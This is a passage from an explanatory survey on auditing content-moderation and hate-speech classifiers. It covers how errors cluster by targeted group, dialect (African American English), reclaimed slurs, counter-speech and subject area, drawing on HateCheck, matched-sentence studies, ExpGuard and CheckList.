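| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

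These accuracies combine false positives and false negatives, but the first BERT model must have missed more hate against women than against any other group. Of the 421 sentences about each group, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. The model got 274 of the sentences about women wrong. At most 96 of those errors were false positives, so it missed at least 178 of the hateful sentences, or 55%. It made at most 130 errors on any other group, so it missed at most 40% of the hateful sentences there.

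The two BERT models have the same design but different weaknesses, and the second did worst on text about disabled people. This suggests that the training data caused much of the unevenness in their errors.

A classifier can give equal results across groups and be equally bad for all of them. Perspective's accuracy was almost the same for every group, but its errors clustered around identity terms in general. It flagged 16% of neutral sentences such as "We are a group of" followed by a group's name, and 46% of positive ones such as "I love" followed by the name, but only 2 of 100 harmless sentences with swear words. The first BERT model flagged almost 80% of both the neutral and the positive sentences. SiftNinja flagged none of them, but only because it flagged very little of anything, and it missed 91% of the hateful texts.

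Röttger and colleagues point out that a good result on such a test shows only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses the test covers. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages, with up to 27 functions in each.

### The same sentence about seven groups

In September 2026, Wang and Song used HateCheck to test four language models from Chinese developers (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). They asked each model to label a text as hateful or non-hateful, state its confidence and give a short reason. They did not define hate speech in the main test.

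Their main comparison uses the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups. For each template t and group g, let e(t, g) be 1 if the model gets the sentence wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error for a group is its error rate minus the average error rate of the other six on the same templates:

Excess error for g = average over t of [e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the six other groups h]

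If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template counts fully towards the excess for women. A template that the model misses for all seven groups adds nothing to any group's excess, because the sentence is difficult whichever group it mentions. Wang and Song calculate the excess separately for the 325 hateful and 96 harmless templates.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Hateful templates whose verdict changed with the group | Excess misses for women, in percentage points (95% interval) |
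|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, computed here over all of HateCheck. It does not show how large a model's gap is. MiniMax has the lowest balanced accuracy and the smallest gap, while DeepSeek has the highest balanced accuracy and the second largest gap.

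Hy4 missed about 30 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or 9%. This was an excess of 8.3 points over its average miss rate for the other groups, which was about 1%. Its miss rate for women was roughly four times its rate over all seven groups, which is a lift of four if we count only hateful sentences. Hy4 also had an excess of 2.9 points for immigrants.

Hy4's 32 false negatives about women came from 13 of HateCheck's functions and included plain expressions of disgust as well as misspelt insults. Hy4 also tended to miss a statement together with its variants. Its errors had a correlation of 0.55 across pairs of test cases with the same correct label, mostly a sentence and a respelling of it. If both members of a pair have the same error rate, the published figures imply that Hy4 gets about 1.3% of these cases wrong overall, but about 55% when it has also got the other member of the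 pair wrong. An auditor who found one of these errors would have good reason to try variants of the same sentence.

The models' stated reasons suggest that many of the errors came from treating hostility towards women as personal rather than as aimed at a group. Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" non-hateful, giving "personal dislike" of an individual as its reason, but labelled the same sentence about trans people hateful because it expressed aversion to them as a group. Wang and Song searched the reasons automatically for templates where the model called the missed sentence personal, or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the template named another group. They found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women, 9 of DeepSeek's 16, 4 of GLM's 6 and neither of MiniMax's 2.

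These reasons are weaker evidence than the verdicts. A model that has called an insult non-hateful must give some reason, and "it is personal" is an obvious choice. The prompt also listed the label before the reason, so the reason may justify a verdict that has another cause. The explanation can still be tested, because if it is right, the model should miss sentences clearly about all women less often than sentences about "women like you" or "that woman".

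Wang and Song tried to reduce the gap by repeating the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, and hardly changed for GLM. Neither fall is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are wide, so the definition may have narrowed the gap. For DeepSeek, the interval ranges from slightly increasing the excess to almost eliminating it.

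The definition also widened another gap. It mentions national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The model now missed 13 statements that it had previously caught, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. *Two Wrongs, No Right* also examines prompt changes, in three other language models. One model missed 73% of offensive texts, and another wrongly flagged 60% of texts that were not hate speech. None of four changes to the prompt, including a request for step-by-step reasoning, worked for all three models.

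### False positives that disappear in matched sentences

On HateCheck's harmless texts, by contrast, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This apparent cluster around one identity may partly reflect which texts HateCheck includes for each group. Some harmless texts exist only for certain groups, mainly texts with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people were of this kind.

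On the templates that all seven groups share, GLM's excess of false positives for Black people was only 3.6 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the other apparent gaps in false positives also shrank towards zero. The gaps in false negatives remained, because the missed statements about women had exact counterparts for the other groups.

The false positives that dropped out of the matched comparison are still errors, and they still affect Black people. But their likely cause is different, and so is the place to look for more. An auditor who took GLM's 10.4% at face value might test hundreds of ordinary sentences about Black people and find little, because the errors mostly depend on a particular use of language. A small gap in false positives could easily go unnoticed in the matched comparison, because there are only 96 harmless templates and a single error changes a group's rate by about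 one percentage point.

The same problem makes audits of real comments hard to interpret. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) compared how often four commercial classifiers flagged comments about different groups. They found the largest differences for sexual orientation and the worst results for OpenAI's classifier. The comments came from the collection that Borkan and colleagues published, in which 28% of comments about gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 23% of those about heterosexual people, so even a perfect classifier would probably flag comments about these groups at different rates.

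*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used matched sentences and found OpenAI's classifier the least biased of the five tested. The two studies measured different things, and the matched test is better evidence about identity terms.

### Errors that several models share

If four models erred independently, the chance that all of them misclassify a text would be the product of their four error rates. Wang and Song calculated this separately for each HateCheck function, so that functions that are hard for every model would not inflate the result. Independent errors would have produced about 2.7 texts that all four models got wrong. They found 26, 9.5 times as many (95% interval 5.7 to 15.8).

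Twenty-four of the 26 texts, such as "You are human garbage", were abuse of individuals or of targets that are not protected groups. HateCheck labels them non-hateful because they don't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group, but all four models classified them as hate speech. The models' definition of hate speech seems to be broader than HateCheck's. Retraining to fix this apparent error cluster makes sense only after deciding what the classifier should count as hate.

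Wang and Song found the same thing with film reviews that people had edited to reverse their sentiment. All four models gave answers that contradicted the label on 170 of about 4,880 reviews. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Almost half of the 170 were negative reviews edited to be positive, and the models' explanations mentioned leftover criticism or sarcasm. Some of these labels may be wrong, as they were for most of the images that all of Guo's classifiers misjudged.

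Shared errors are also common in other tasks. When a question has more than two possible answers, researchers can check whether models that get it wrong choose the same wrong answer. On multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate.

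A second classifier helps find only the errors it doesn't share with the first. MiniMax missed only two of the hateful statements about women, so comparing it with Hy4 would expose nearly all of the 30 that Hy4 missed. Comparing the four models would not expose the 26 errors that all of them made.

The models' own confidence is also a better guide to errors for some models than for others. GLM and DeepSeek usually reported lower confidence when they were wrong, but MiniMax reported confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors. No model was systematically less confident in its errors about one group than about another. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) likewise found that several language models' accuracy varied across targeted groups, and that the models were too overconfident for their stated certainty to be reliable.

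### What has changed since 2018

False positives on simple harmless sentences have become much rarer, at least in the better systems. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) reported that language models such as GPT-3.5 flagged harmless texts merely because they mentioned certain groups. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested seven newer systems on more than 1.3 million template sentences about 125 groups. Most of the systems gave positive sentences without slurs an average hate score below 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perspective and a moderation service from Mistral averaged about 0.1.

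Some of the remaining high scores may not be errors, depending on what a site wants to remove. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, and OpenAI's gave them 0.02. A site that wants to remove praise for white nationalists would count OpenAI's score as the mistake.

Commercial services still showed the old pattern, however. Hartmann and colleagues tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon between March and August 2024. They made about 35,000 pairs of sentences, some from templates and some from real posts, by replacing terms for majority groups with terms for minority groups. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service. "Gay" raised them most, by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people, by contrast, usually scored slightly lower than "white".

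The likely cause is still present in the data too. In HateXplain, 85% of the posts that contained one of the study's neutral terms for a minority group were hate speech. A classifier trained on such posts can reduce its training error by relying on the terms, as Jigsaw's early models could.

Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to the score in a sample of the services' false positives. In 15% to 27% of those from Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the sentence was neutral and the identity term alone seemed to explain the decision. For Perspective the share was 6%, which suggests that Jigsaw's work on this problem had some effect.

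However, swapping terms can miss part of a cluster. Google's service wrongly flagged a large number of harmless statements about Muslims, yet swapping in the study's terms for Muslims did not raise its scores much. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the errors came from related words such as "Islam", which the study did not swap in. An auditor who searches only for the standard names of a group may therefore miss a large cluster.

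Missed hate against women is the more persistent problem. In 2020, one BERT model missed at least 55% of HateCheck's hateful sentences about women. In 2026, Hy4 missed only about 9% of the same sentences, but women were still the group for which it missed the most.

Wang and Song call the weakness structural because it recurs in models with very different designs. Their results suggest it is avoidable, since MiniMax shows almost no gap and Perspective had none in overall accuracy in 2020. Similarities in training data or labelling would explain the pattern better, but nobody has tested this by changing the data, as Dixon and colleagues did for false positives.

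It is also uncertain how far the result extends beyond the four models and HateCheck's short English sentences. The gaps could well be larger in real use, because Perspective's results varied more between groups on real comments than on templates.

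## Do text classifiers' errors cluster by dialect, topic and use of language?

A filter can flag a harmless comment that contains no identity term, for example because the writer uses a particular dialect or quotes an insult to condemn it. Errors cluster most clearly on harmless uses of hateful words. Studies of dialect have repeatedly found large gaps, but most of them compare different texts, so the gap in error rates is uncertain. The evidence that errors cluster by topic is weaker still.

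### African American English in the studies of 2019

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, although many don't use it and some other people do. It has its own words and grammar, such as "she at the library" for "she is at the library". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The first has about 25,000 tweets, labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "none". The second has about 100,000, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or "none".

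The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using another group's model built from census data and 60 million tweets with known locations. The more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labeled "offensive" in the first collection (correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. Each false positive rate below is the share of tweets without a particular label that the classifier wrongly gave that label.

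| Measure | AAE | White-aligned English | All tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection, false positives for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 17.9% |
| First collection, accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Second collection, false positives for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 6.6% |
| Second collection, accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% | 81.4% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English, yet its false positive rate for "offensive" was five times as high on AAE, at 46.3%. This was possible because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive. The classifier erred on only 5.7% of AAE tweets, so at most 12% of them (5.7 / 46.3) can have lacked that label.

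An auditor who sorted the tweets by dialect alone would miss this cluster. The error rate is 5.7% for all AAE tweets and 8.6% overall, a lift of about 0.7, so AAE tweets look safer than average. But among AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the error rate is at least 46.3% and the lift at least 5.4. The problem may be larger still, because the test cannot reveal labelling mistakes that the classifier has learned.

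Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the pattern depended on the collection. They trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in each of five collections, including the two that Sap and colleagues used. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language the same dialect model strongly associated with Black Americans (1.1 million tweets) or white Americans (14.5 million).

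| Training collection and label | Black-aligned tweets given the label | White-aligned tweets given the label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| 25,000 tweets, "hate speech" | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| 92,000 tweets, "abusive" | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| 92,000 tweets, "hateful" | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| 20,000 tweets, "harassment" | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| 17,000 tweets, "sexism" | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
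| 7,000 tweets, "sexism" | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |

Feminist and anti-racist activists had labelled the smallest collection, so expert annotators did not prevent the gap. The only significant difference in the other direction was that one classifier labelled 0.1% of black-aligned tweets and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets as racism.

These figures are flagging rates rather than error rates, because nobody had labelled the millions of tweets as harmful or harmless. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of tweets may differ in content. To partly address this, they compared tweets from each group that contained the same word. They did this for two words, a spelling of the n-word that many Black Americans use innocuously and a common sexist insult.

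Among tweets containing the n-word, the writer's dialect hardly affected whether the classifier with the largest overall gap flagged them. It labelled 99.6% of black-aligned tweets with the word and 99.2% of white-aligned ones as hateful or offensive. But the word was fifteen times as common in black-aligned tweets, so treating everyone who used it alike still affected Black users more. A classifier trained to detect sexism still flagged a larger share of black-aligned tweets with the word (14.7%) than white-aligned ones (10.0%).

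The two words can explain at most a quarter of the overall difference. The first classifier flagged 22.2% of all black-aligned tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. At most 3.95% of black-aligned tweets and at least 0.5% of white-aligned tweets contained either word. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing them, they would account for at most 3.5 points of the gap. The rest must come from other words, grammar or real differences in content.

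### How annotators contribute

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators judge AAE more harshly when they aren't thinking about its dialect. They collected five judgements of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different annotators in each. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's estimated dialect and was told to treat it as a sign of the writer's race. The third was asked to consider the writer's likely race.

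| Annotators' answers about AAE tweets | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", it could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes", it offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made annotators significantly less likely to judge that a tweet could offend someone. Only the prompt about race significantly affected whether annotators said a tweet offended them personally. All three groups judged the same tweets, so differences in content can't explain these results.

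The experiment doesn't establish which labels were right. The annotators, three quarters of whom were white, may have understood the tweets better or may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues point out. The researchers also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment shows a likely source of the false positives but not how many it causes.

To find out which annotators rate AAE as toxic, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran a follow-up study, *Annotators with Attitudes*, in which 641 people rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Those annotators also tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation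 of −0.51. Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

In the study's second part, 173 people rated 571 posts, some of which also contained vulgar language. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist, and annotators with traditional values also found them more offensive. Together, the two studies suggest that recruiting annotators of a different race might help less than telling annotators about the dialect. This comparison is tentative because the first part of the later study included only five AAE posts, none of them vulgar.

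### Gaps in scores and gaps in errors

The classifiers in those studies are old, but some later models show a similar gap in scores. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard American English. The model is freely available and was trained on comments that Jigsaw had published. Its mean toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. For "identity hate", the means were 0.046 and 0.005, a ratio that Ghimire puts at 8.8.

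These differences do not yet show a gap in error rates, because nobody had labelled the tweets as toxic or harmless. A mean score depends on how many of the tweets are toxic as well as on how the model scores each kind:

Mean score = toxic share × mean score of toxic tweets + harmless share × mean score of harmless tweets

With some invented but plausible numbers, two quite different situations produce roughly the means that Ghimire found.

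| Tweets | Toxic share | Mean score of toxic tweets | Mean score of harmless tweets | Mean score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 11.5% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| AAE, if more of the sampled tweets are toxic | 27% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| AAE, if harmless tweets score higher | 11.5% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

In the second row, the model treats the dialects identically. In the third, it scores harmless AAE tweets four times as high as harmless tweets in standard English, but the number of false positives is unknown. If every harmless AAE tweet scored 0.20, a threshold of 0.5 would produce no false positives. If a fifth of them scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, the false positive rate would be about 20%. The median score for AAE was about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must have raised the mean. Someone would have to read those tweets to see whether they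 were toxic.

Ghimire also plots false positive rates for the two dialects, and the rate for AAE is higher at every threshold between the extremes. The calculation assumes, as Ghimire acknowledges, that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, so every correctly flagged tweet counts as a false positive.

One way to measure the gap in errors between dialects is to have people who know each dialect label a sample of tweets written in it, then compare how often the classifier flags the harmless ones as toxic. This removes the effect of one dialect's sample having a larger share of toxic tweets. The harmless tweets could still differ in subject or tone, so a gap would not prove that dialect caused it.

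A matched design deals with that problem by expressing the same content in both dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), a study of language models, used both approaches. In one setting it paired AAE tweets with direct translations into standard English, and in the other it sampled tweets in the two dialects separately. For n pairs of harmless texts, the difference in false positive rates is:

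Difference = (1/n) × Σᵢ [flag(AAE version of text i) − flag(standard version of text i)]

Here flag is 1 if the classifier flags a text and 0 otherwise. As with HateCheck's matched sentences, a text affects the result only if the classifier's decision on it changes.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) applies this design to 19 models used as annotators. It uses 15 pairs of introductions and 20 pairs of messages, and the texts in each pair differ only in documented features of AAE such as "ain't" and "gon'". The study put each question to each model 50 times and collected 144,402 responses, but its main test treats each pair as one observation. It asked about toxicity only for messages, so the toxicity result rests on 20 pairs. Repeating a question makes the answer for each text more precise but doesn't provide more examples of the dialect.

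Researchers also have to decide what belongs to the dialect. In a 2019 example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%. The second sentence is just as harmless to AAE speakers, but it contains a word that others may consider vulgar. One of Ghimire's pairs, "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", differs only in grammar. Researchers can use pairs like the first to measure how a filter treats AAE as people use it, and pairs like the second to test whether grammar alone causes errors. A filter could do well on the second test and badly on the first.

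Studies of other kinds of system suggest that dialect does not always make rejection more likely. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two language models refused fewer requests when the instructions were in AAE or Singaporean English. By contrast, *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American language in reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training.

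### Harmless uses of hateful words

People can use the same word to attack someone, express solidarity or report what another person said. HateCheck, the set of short test texts from the earlier comparisons between groups, includes such contrasts. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) pick out the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the non-hateful "We fought hard for queer rights".

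The four classifiers that Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 and 2021 correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless texts with reclaimed slurs, but made almost no mistakes on harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that harmless swearing is common in training data and harmless slurs are rare. Even SiftNinja, which caught few of the hateful texts, flagged at least 60% of the texts with reclaimed slurs, so its errors on them did not come from flagging too much in general.

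In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke down the errors of three small language models on HateCheck. They asked each model whether a text was hate speech, using many definitions of the term, and averaged the results.

| Kind of text | Llama 3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: condemns hate by quoting it | 93.8% | 76.6% | 84.8% |
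| Harmless: condemns hate by referring to it | 80.5% | 42.1% | 68.9% |
| Harmless: uses a reclaimed slur | 70.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Harmless: swears | 5.7% | 0.5% | 26.2% |
| Harmless: neutral statement with an identity term | 8.0% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Hateful: uses a slur | 5.2% | 39.0% | 18.0% |

The figures are error rates, so those in the last row are miss rates. All three models did worst on counter-speech that quotes hate, such as "If you say 'I hate gay people,' then you are a bigot!" They rarely misclassified neutral statements about the same group. The errors therefore cluster around a use of language, and an auditor who searched only by the word "gay" would mix these texts with others that the models handled well.

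Mistral distinguished hateful slurs from reclaimed ones better than Llama did. It flagged 61% of the hateful uses and 5% of the reclaimed ones, a difference of 56 points, while Llama flagged 95% and 71%, a difference of 24 points. Comparing these differences is fairer than comparing false positive rates alone, because Mistral's low rate is partly due to its flagging less often in general, and it missed 39% of the hateful texts with slurs.

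Changing the definition of hate helped some models and hurt others. Melis and colleagues grouped seven kinds of harmless text that resemble hate, including counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. Llama misclassified 48% of them without a definition and 60% with the best basic definition for HateCheck. Adding a list of protected characteristics and a sentence that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions reduced this to 54%, still worse than with no definition. For Mistral, the longer definition reduced these errors from 35% to 23%, but the share of hate with altered spelling that it missed rose from 21% to 29%.

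More recent language models must do much better on average. The four that Wang and Song tested in 2026 had balanced accuracies of at least 0.953 on HateCheck. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on hateful and harmless texts, and neither can exceed 1. Each model's accuracy on the harmless texts was therefore at least 2 × 0.953 − 1, or 0.906, so none flagged more than 9.4% of them. Those errors could still be concentrated in counter-speech.

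The best models have improved, but their errors still cluster in some cases. Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services they tested in 2024 flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, and missed hate in coded language. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, using pairs of texts with similar wording but different purposes. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a single native speaker at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but performance remained close to chance for Arabic and Hindi in Latin script.

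Real examples show that the problem extends beyond slurs. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless sentences containing queer slang from Reddit, podcasts and subtitles. The sentences cover more than 500 terms. Thirty-three volunteers checked a sample and agreed moderately well with the researcher who did most of the labelling about whether a sentence was harmful.

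Veloso and colleagues ran two classifiers on the collection with a threshold of 0.5. A simple classifier used to filter training data for language models flagged 7.8% of the sentences, and a version of BERT trained on ToxiGen flagged 31.2%. Sentences with reclaimed slurs had the highest scores, but some with terms such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family" scored as high. The word "cunty", a compliment in queer slang, also scored high, perhaps because the classifiers responded to the insult it comes from.

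These false positive rates alone cannot show that queer slang is an error cluster. Veloso and colleagues report no rate for ordinary harmless sentences from the same sources, so lift cannot be calculated. The second classifier might flag nearly a third of all informal writing. Differences between terms within the collection are more informative, though they partly depend on the classifier. One gave its highest scores to gay men's slang and the other to bisexual women's slang. Both gave high scores to some terms from drag culture, many of which came from Black and Latino communities, so dialect and use of language may overlap.

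Researchers wrote the HateCheck texts to be difficult, so the figures are limited evidence of a site's overall error rate. That rate also depends on how often people write each kind of text, and a site might see few comments that quote hate. The figures can still be used to compare a filter's errors across uses of language. A filter that flags 94% of one kind of harmless text and 8% of another will treat people who write the first kind far worse, even if there are few of them.

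### Differences between subjects

Topics are harder to compare than dialects because a change of subject usually changes the words, the tone and the kind of harm at once. But Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give separate results for finance, medicine and law in *ExpGuard*. They tested classifiers that check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. A classifier needs specialist knowledge to recognise some of the harmful requests. One asks for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. Haircuts are reductions that lenders apply to the value of risky assets, and hiding them could mislead an investor, but nothing in the request's wording is rude or threatening.

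The test set has 2,275 examples, and the results are F1 scores. F1 combines missed harm and false alarms into one number:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false positives + false negatives)

| Classifier | Requests: finance | Requests: medicine | Requests: law | Answers: finance | Answers: medicine | Answers: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
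| Aegis-Guard, stricter version | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 88.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 2.4 | 38.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 9.8 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

Medicine was the weakest subject for six of the eight classifiers based on language models that the study tested on requests, and for nine of the twelve it tested on answers. ShieldGemma, in contrast, did best on medicine.

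Part of the difference could come from the test set, because F1 depends on the share of examples that are harmful, even if a classifier's error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 84 if half the texts are harmful and 76 if a quarter are. WildGuard's differences on requests are no larger than this 8-point difference. For its 20-point gap between medical and legal answers to arise this way at these error rates, the harmful share would have to fall from about half to about 12%.

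The labels are also less certain for medicine and law. Three language models labelled the examples, and people with banking experience checked only the financial ones. They agreed closely with the models, but the models may have labelled questions about drugs or medical procedures less accurately. If the models often mislabelled medical examples, every classifier would appear worse on medicine.

Classifiers don't necessarily do worse on specialised subjects than on general ones. WildGuard scored 84.4 on the specialised requests combined and averaged 84.2 on six general tests. Llama Guard 3 did worse on the specialised requests (71.1 against 78.9), and Aegis-Guard did better (82.9 against 75.5). Perspective scored only 0.3 on them, but it is designed to detect rude comments rather than requests for harmful advice, so its low score reflects the type of harm rather than the subject.

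Missing training examples probably explain some of the errors. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard with and without their examples from the three subjects. Including them raised its F1 from 85.3 to 93.3 on specialised requests, but only from 92.0 to 92.7 on answers. The same automatic process produced the training and test examples, so ExpGuard may have improved partly by learning the style of the requests rather than the subjects.

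A toxicity classifier's errors might cluster on political opinion, since people often express it in strong language. *Beyond Accuracy* found political comments among one classifier's false positives, but a list of errors doesn't show how many harmless political comments the classifier passed. A fair test would compare the false positive rate on harmless political comments with the rate on equally forceful harmless comments about something else, such as sport. Auditors could also test pairs of opposing opinions, such as "Taxes should be much higher" and "Taxes should be much lower", to see whether a classifier treats one side differently.

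## How does an auditor find the first error?

An auditor can find errors by testing random inputs, but this is a slow way to find a particular cluster. The filter from the earlier example misclassifies 80 comments about deafness in a set of 10,000, so an auditor would check about 125 random comments, on average, to find one of them. An auditor who suspected a problem with comments about deafness would need to check only two or three of those. Most other methods therefore start from a suspicion about where the classifier fails, and what they miss depends on where that suspicion comes from.

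### Reports from users

People come across a classifier's errors in everyday use. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, studied what developers can learn from users' descriptions of them. They trained a model that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces with over 99% accuracy, and collected 163 short explanations of why it had failed on particular photographs. Ten experienced practitioners then explored the explanations with a tool that places similar phrases close together on a map. Seven suspected that the model had trouble with thin, clear or missing rims, and five suspected trouble with dark or tinted lenses.

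The explanations came from paid workers after the researchers showed them photographs that the model had misclassified. Real users must notice an error before they can explain it. Readers of a forum can report an abusive comment that the filter missed, but often only the writer knows when it removes a harmless one. Users must also understand the input and see the output, so user reports are of little use for some classifiers, such as those for financial data.

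Reports also leave out the cases the classifier got right. Many complaints about thin rims could mean that the model often fails on them, or just that many people wear them. The user's explanation may be wrong too. Cabrera and colleagues point out that the model might miss clear glasses because the people in those photographs wore them low on the face. Their tool lets a developer test the model on new photographs that fit the description, or edit a photograph (by darkening the rims, for example) and see whether the prediction changes.

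The practitioners' suspicions were useful for repairing the classifier. Adding 673 photographs from the groups they suspected to the training data helped more, at almost every training set size, than adding 644 other new photographs of people with and without glasses. The benefit shrank as the original training set grew.

### Tests for each linguistic ability

Without any reports, an auditor can work through a list of things that a text classifier should be able to do. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed such a method, CheckList, in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, which is unrelated to the 2026 toxicity study with the same short title. Their list includes handling negation, synonyms, typos, names and the order of events. For each ability, the tester tries to write three types of test:

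- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known labels. A sentiment classifier, which labels texts as positive, negative or neutral, should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the verdict, such as replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect on the score is predictable. Adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make its score more positive.

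Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same classifier, so an auditor can run them on any collection of real texts without correct labels. But a classifier passes an invariance test if it gives the same wrong answer for both versions of a text.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested commercial sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019. All three failed on at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Google's classifier also failed 20.8% of the tests that only changed a location.

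An ordinary test set can easily hide this kind of error, because a model can do well on a broad slice of the data and still get most of a narrower slice inside it wrong. A version of BERT trained on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed 84.8% of the CheckList sentences in which the negation came at the end.

The method also helped people who already tested their classifiers carefully. The team behind Microsoft's classifier already had its own tests for negation. In about five hours with CheckList, the team devised about 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about.

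In a more controlled study, 18 people each spent two hours testing a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. A third got no guidance, a third got the list of abilities, and a third got both the list and tools for writing templates.

| Average per person | No guidance | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
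| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
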